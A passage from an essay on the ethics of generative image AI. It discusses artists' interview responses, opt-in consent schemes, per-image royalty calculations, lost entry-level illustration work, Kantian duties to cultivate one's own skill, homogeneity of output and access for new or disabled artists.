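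The 15 queer artists whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed were more hostile. Their average attitude to generative AI was 2.1 on a scale from 1 (strongly dislike) to 5. A fan artist said that asking for consent would make AI "a lot more ethical", but she still feared that people would use the models to make sexual or insulting pictures. Another artist no longer posted work online, and didn't trust companies to respect an opt-out or to leave a forgotten old blog alone. Some worried more about employment than about training. One wanted artists to campaign for workers' rights instead of debating whether anyone should use AI. Several saw little wrong with private use but objected to using it for profit.

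Peng, Qian and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 novice artists in the United States for *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation*. One objected that every generated picture harms the environment. Licensing artists' work would not change that. Power saws and darkrooms also harm the environment, in proportion to the electricity and chemicals they use.

These studies are small, and their volunteers may hold stronger opinions than most artists. The studies are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is. Still, many people in the two larger groups wanted developers to ask for consent, and several of them said that asking wouldn't remove all their worries.

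### Asking once or every time

Developers who offer artists a choice often let them opt out, which Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, describe as opting everyone in by default. A website can publish a file called robots.txt to tell automatic crawlers which pages to leave alone. But an artist often can't edit the file on the site that shows her work, other people repost her pictures elsewhere, and some crawlers ignore the file. She also couldn't opt out of every AI system separately. *Don't train your model on my novel* reports that a sizeable minority of recent novels have a statement on the copyright page forbidding AI training, though it probably has no legal force.

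Opting in to training is also a crude choice, because an artist who agrees can't control what users later make. A developer could train a second model on pictures the first one generated, and then nobody could trace the artist's contribution. Hutiri and colleagues therefore want systems to check consent again whenever a user makes a request. The system would assume that artists had refused unless they had explicitly agreed. An artist could allow some uses and forbid others, such as political posters, and software agents would check each request against those conditions.

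This check would suit the product designer who worried about the far right. It would also let Greg Rutkowski refuse prompts that include his name or charge for them, and a user who paid him would be much more like an ordinary client. But the check works only while the model runs on a company's computers, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out. It also does nothing about requests that don't draw on any particular artist, such as one for a plain drawing of a lighthouse, which the user can get without hiring an illustrator.

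Hutiri and colleagues work at Sony AI, whose parent company owns a large music business and could earn money from such a system. Their worked example is from music, where record companies already track who owns each song. Nobody keeps comparable records for most illustrations.

### Four cents a picture

Suppose a developer shared 100 million dollars equally among 2.3 billion training pictures:

$100,000,000 ÷ 2,300,000,000 ≈ $0.043

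Each picture would earn about four cents, and an illustrator with 300 pictures would receive 13 dollars. If the developer had used only 160 million pictures, the same illustrator would receive about 188 dollars. Anthropic's settlement paid far more per work, but it covered pirated copies of many fewer books.

A royalty on each generated picture could raise more. OpenAI's customers make about 4 billion images a week, so a charge of one cent an image would bring in 40 million dollars a week, or about 2.1 billion a year. Split among 2.3 billion pictures, that is about 90 cents each, and the same illustrator would get about 270 dollars a year. An artist whose name people put in prompts could earn much more. If one request in 100,000 named Rutkowski and he received the whole cent, he would earn 400 dollars a week.

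Payment could therefore settle the complaint about free riding, if artists accepted the price. But it wouldn't make up for lost work, because much of the money would go to people who hadn't lost any. A pool pays people for pictures they have already published, while a generator takes work from whoever would have won the next commission. A photographer who uploaded 50,000 stock pictures years ago would collect more than 2,000 dollars, and an illustrator who left art school this summer would collect almost nothing.

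### First jobs

A licensed generator takes as much work from illustrators as an unlicensed one of the same quality and price. Photography had a similar effect on painters of portrait miniatures. By a commonly cited count, the Royal Academy exhibited 300 miniatures in 1830 and 33 in 1870. Some miniaturists became photographers or coloured photographs by hand, and illustrators may likewise find work using generators.

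A trade can also lose its beginners while its experts still have plenty of work. A 20-year-old freelance writer told Kyi and colleagues that she received far fewer orders than a couple of years earlier. Small, cheap jobs let beginners improve while they earn something, as apprentices did when they painted backgrounds for a master. A client who generates the picture instead saves money and has little reason to pay to train an illustrator whom somebody else may hire in ten years. If most clients do this, there will eventually be too few experienced illustrators, even for clients willing to pay for one.

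Cameras and power tools probably did less of this kind of damage. Photographic studios employed assistants to prepare plates and retouch negatives, and a workshop with a power saw still had to teach apprentices how to make a joint. But a generator can do many of the simple jobs that illustrators start with. One of the queer artists also expected managers to allow two days for work that used to take a week, which is a familiar result of faster machines.

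Not all automated work would have gone to beginners. A visual development artist with 17 years' experience told Kyi and colleagues that she admired an animated *Spider-Verse* film. As she understood it, the film had used AI to keep its hand-drawn lines consistent from frame to frame. She said this would have been impractical by hand, and that people had set the style and left the "grunt work" to the software. If she is right, no animator lost work to the software, because the studio would not have paid anyone to do it by hand. But studios do pay people for other grunt work, and many animators start their careers doing it.

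### Skill and duties to oneself

Suppose someone who draws badly but enjoys it gives up drawing because an AI generator does it better. Kant thought people have a duty to develop their own abilities, so on his view she may have wronged herself, even though she hasn't wronged another artist. *Should I Use ChatGPT to Write My Papers?* (Aylsworth and Castro, 2024) applies a version of this duty to students.

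They don't think that losing an ability is always bad. Few people regret that they can't churn butter or change a typewriter ribbon, and Uber drivers manage without memorising the 25,000 streets that a London taxi driver has to learn. What matters morally is the ability to decide for oneself what is worth doing. Kant called the capacity to set and pursue one's own ends "humanity". Their argument has four steps:

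1. People have a duty to cultivate their humanity, because it is valuable for its own sake.
2. Anyone with a duty to cultivate something should take a good and unique opportunity to do so, unless they have a good reason not to.
3. Writing one's own humanities essay is such an opportunity, because it gives students practice in weighing reasons and values when they are deciding how to live.
4. So students should write their own humanities essays.

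Aylsworth and Castro wrote about essays, and some of their examples count against extending their argument to pictures. They think nobody is obliged to get better at chess or to cut vegetables like a great chef, and drawing a convincing hand seems much the same. But making art can help people find out what they care about. One of the artists in the study by Taylor and colleagues said she had come to understand she was queer through fan fiction and fan art. A novice told Peng and colleagues that a generated picture of a character looked quite unlike the one the artist had first imagined. The artist regretted not having put the original idea into words first, because the picture had influenced it. This is close to Aylsworth and Castro's worry, since the software had affected what the artist wanted to make.

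Even if the duty extends to art, it leaves people a lot of freedom. Aylsworth and Castro call it an imperfect duty, which people must sometimes act on but can fulfil in different ways. Someone who generates birthday cards and keeps a thoughtful diary hasn't neglected the duty. Aylsworth and Castro also distinguish learners from experts. Today's best chess players study with computers, but they can do this only because they first learned to play. An experienced illustrator who uses a generator is therefore in a different position from an art student who uses one to do her life-drawing homework.

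*The Formula of Humanity and AI Use* (Sticker, 2026) criticises the argument, and *Using AI, Using Humanity* (Aylsworth and Castro, 2026) defends it against three of Sticker's objections. Sticker says that Aylsworth and Castro's conception of humanity is ambiguous. "Humanity" could mean a capacity that every rational person already has or a skill that improves with practice, and skipping an essay would affect only the skill.

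Sticker also objects that the argument absurdly implies every student should specialise in the humanities. A similar argument about art might oblige everybody to take up painting. An imperfect duty seems to avoid this problem, since it leaves a physics student free to reflect on her values in other ways. But that freedom also makes it hard to condemn any particular use of a generator.

Finally, Sticker prefers to rely on Kant's rule against treating other people merely as means. His concern is with workers, and he thinks Kant's philosophy can also explain why being a means is valuable. The point applies to an illustrator who gets a licence fee every year but no longer gets commissions. Nobody has used her work without her agreement, but like the miniature painters, she has lost the chance to be useful to others through something she does well.

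Cameras also led people to give up a skill. Many educated travellers and naturalists used to draw because they had no other way to record what they saw, and far fewer did once cameras were cheap. Hardly anyone thinks they wronged themselves by stopping. Image generators give more reason for concern, at least for users who accept whatever comes back, because those users also give up choosing what goes into the picture.

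### Sameness

The visual development artist who admired the *Spider-Verse* film also predicted that AI would make companies even less willing to pay for anything new, leading to "sequels after sequels". Peng and colleagues cite research that found the most novel artworks were becoming more novel over time, while average novelty was falling.

Some of this sameness comes from how developers choose their data. Taylor and colleagues report that developers commonly select attractive training pictures with a program that rates realistic art above abstract or surreal art. Several of the artists they interviewed preferred the strange images of early generators, which one fondly called "pretty freaky".

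Licensing the training pictures wouldn't make a model's output more varied and might make it less so. Photographers usually take stock pictures to suit as many buyers as possible, so a model trained on them may produce blander work than one trained on the whole web. A model trained on public-domain work would lean towards the nineteenth century. A model trained only on an artist's own pictures would have the narrowest range, which is the danger Reynolds warned his students about.

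People made similar complaints about machines in the nineteenth century. Photographic studios posed their customers beside much the same column and curtain, and William Morris attacked factory-made ornament. Dull portraits didn't wrong anybody, and a customer could always go to a better photographer. AI-generated pictures can be harder to avoid. An illustrator told Kyi and colleagues that the image libraries she paid to use for inspiration were full of AI pictures passing as human work, and finding anything useful now took much longer.

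### Access

The tool analogy is most convincing for a licensed generator. Its users still borrow other people's skill, but with permission and for a fee, as a woodworker does when he buys a jig. Designers and visual artists in the study by Kyi and colleagues said they preferred generators trained on licensed or public-domain images, such as Firefly. The remaining worries about jobs, skills and sameness are ones people have also had about ordinary tools.

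Defenders can add that generators let more people make pictures. Adobe advertises Firefly as a way to take on work that was "once out of reach", and Silk points out that more people may make art for themselves even if fewer make a living from it. Photography came partly from the same wish. William Henry Fox Talbot, one of its inventors, began thinking about the idea in 1833 after failing to sketch the scenery at Lake Como. Talbot could have taken drawing lessons, so someone whose hands shake too much to hold a pencil has a stronger claim to such help than he did.

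Disabled people don't all welcome generators, though. Taylor and colleagues cite research in which disabled artists used generative AI to work in new media and help with side tasks such as writing, while considering whether each use fitted their values. They also cite an American survey in which disabled people were more negative about AI than others.

People also differ in what they want access to. The novices Peng and colleagues interviewed mostly made art because they enjoyed it or liked the company of other artists. They wanted help with finding and combining reference pictures, learning techniques and getting feedback. One wanted a program that would say "no, you can do it" whenever she felt like giving up. A finished picture wouldn't meet most of these needs, although the same technology might.

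Access is a good reason to build image generators, but a weak reason to train them without permission, because a licensed generator could offer the same access. A defender of unlicensed training would have to show that licences would make generators much worse, or too expensive for the people who need them. If the royalty were one cent an image, someone who made a hundred pictures a month would pay one dollar more a month.
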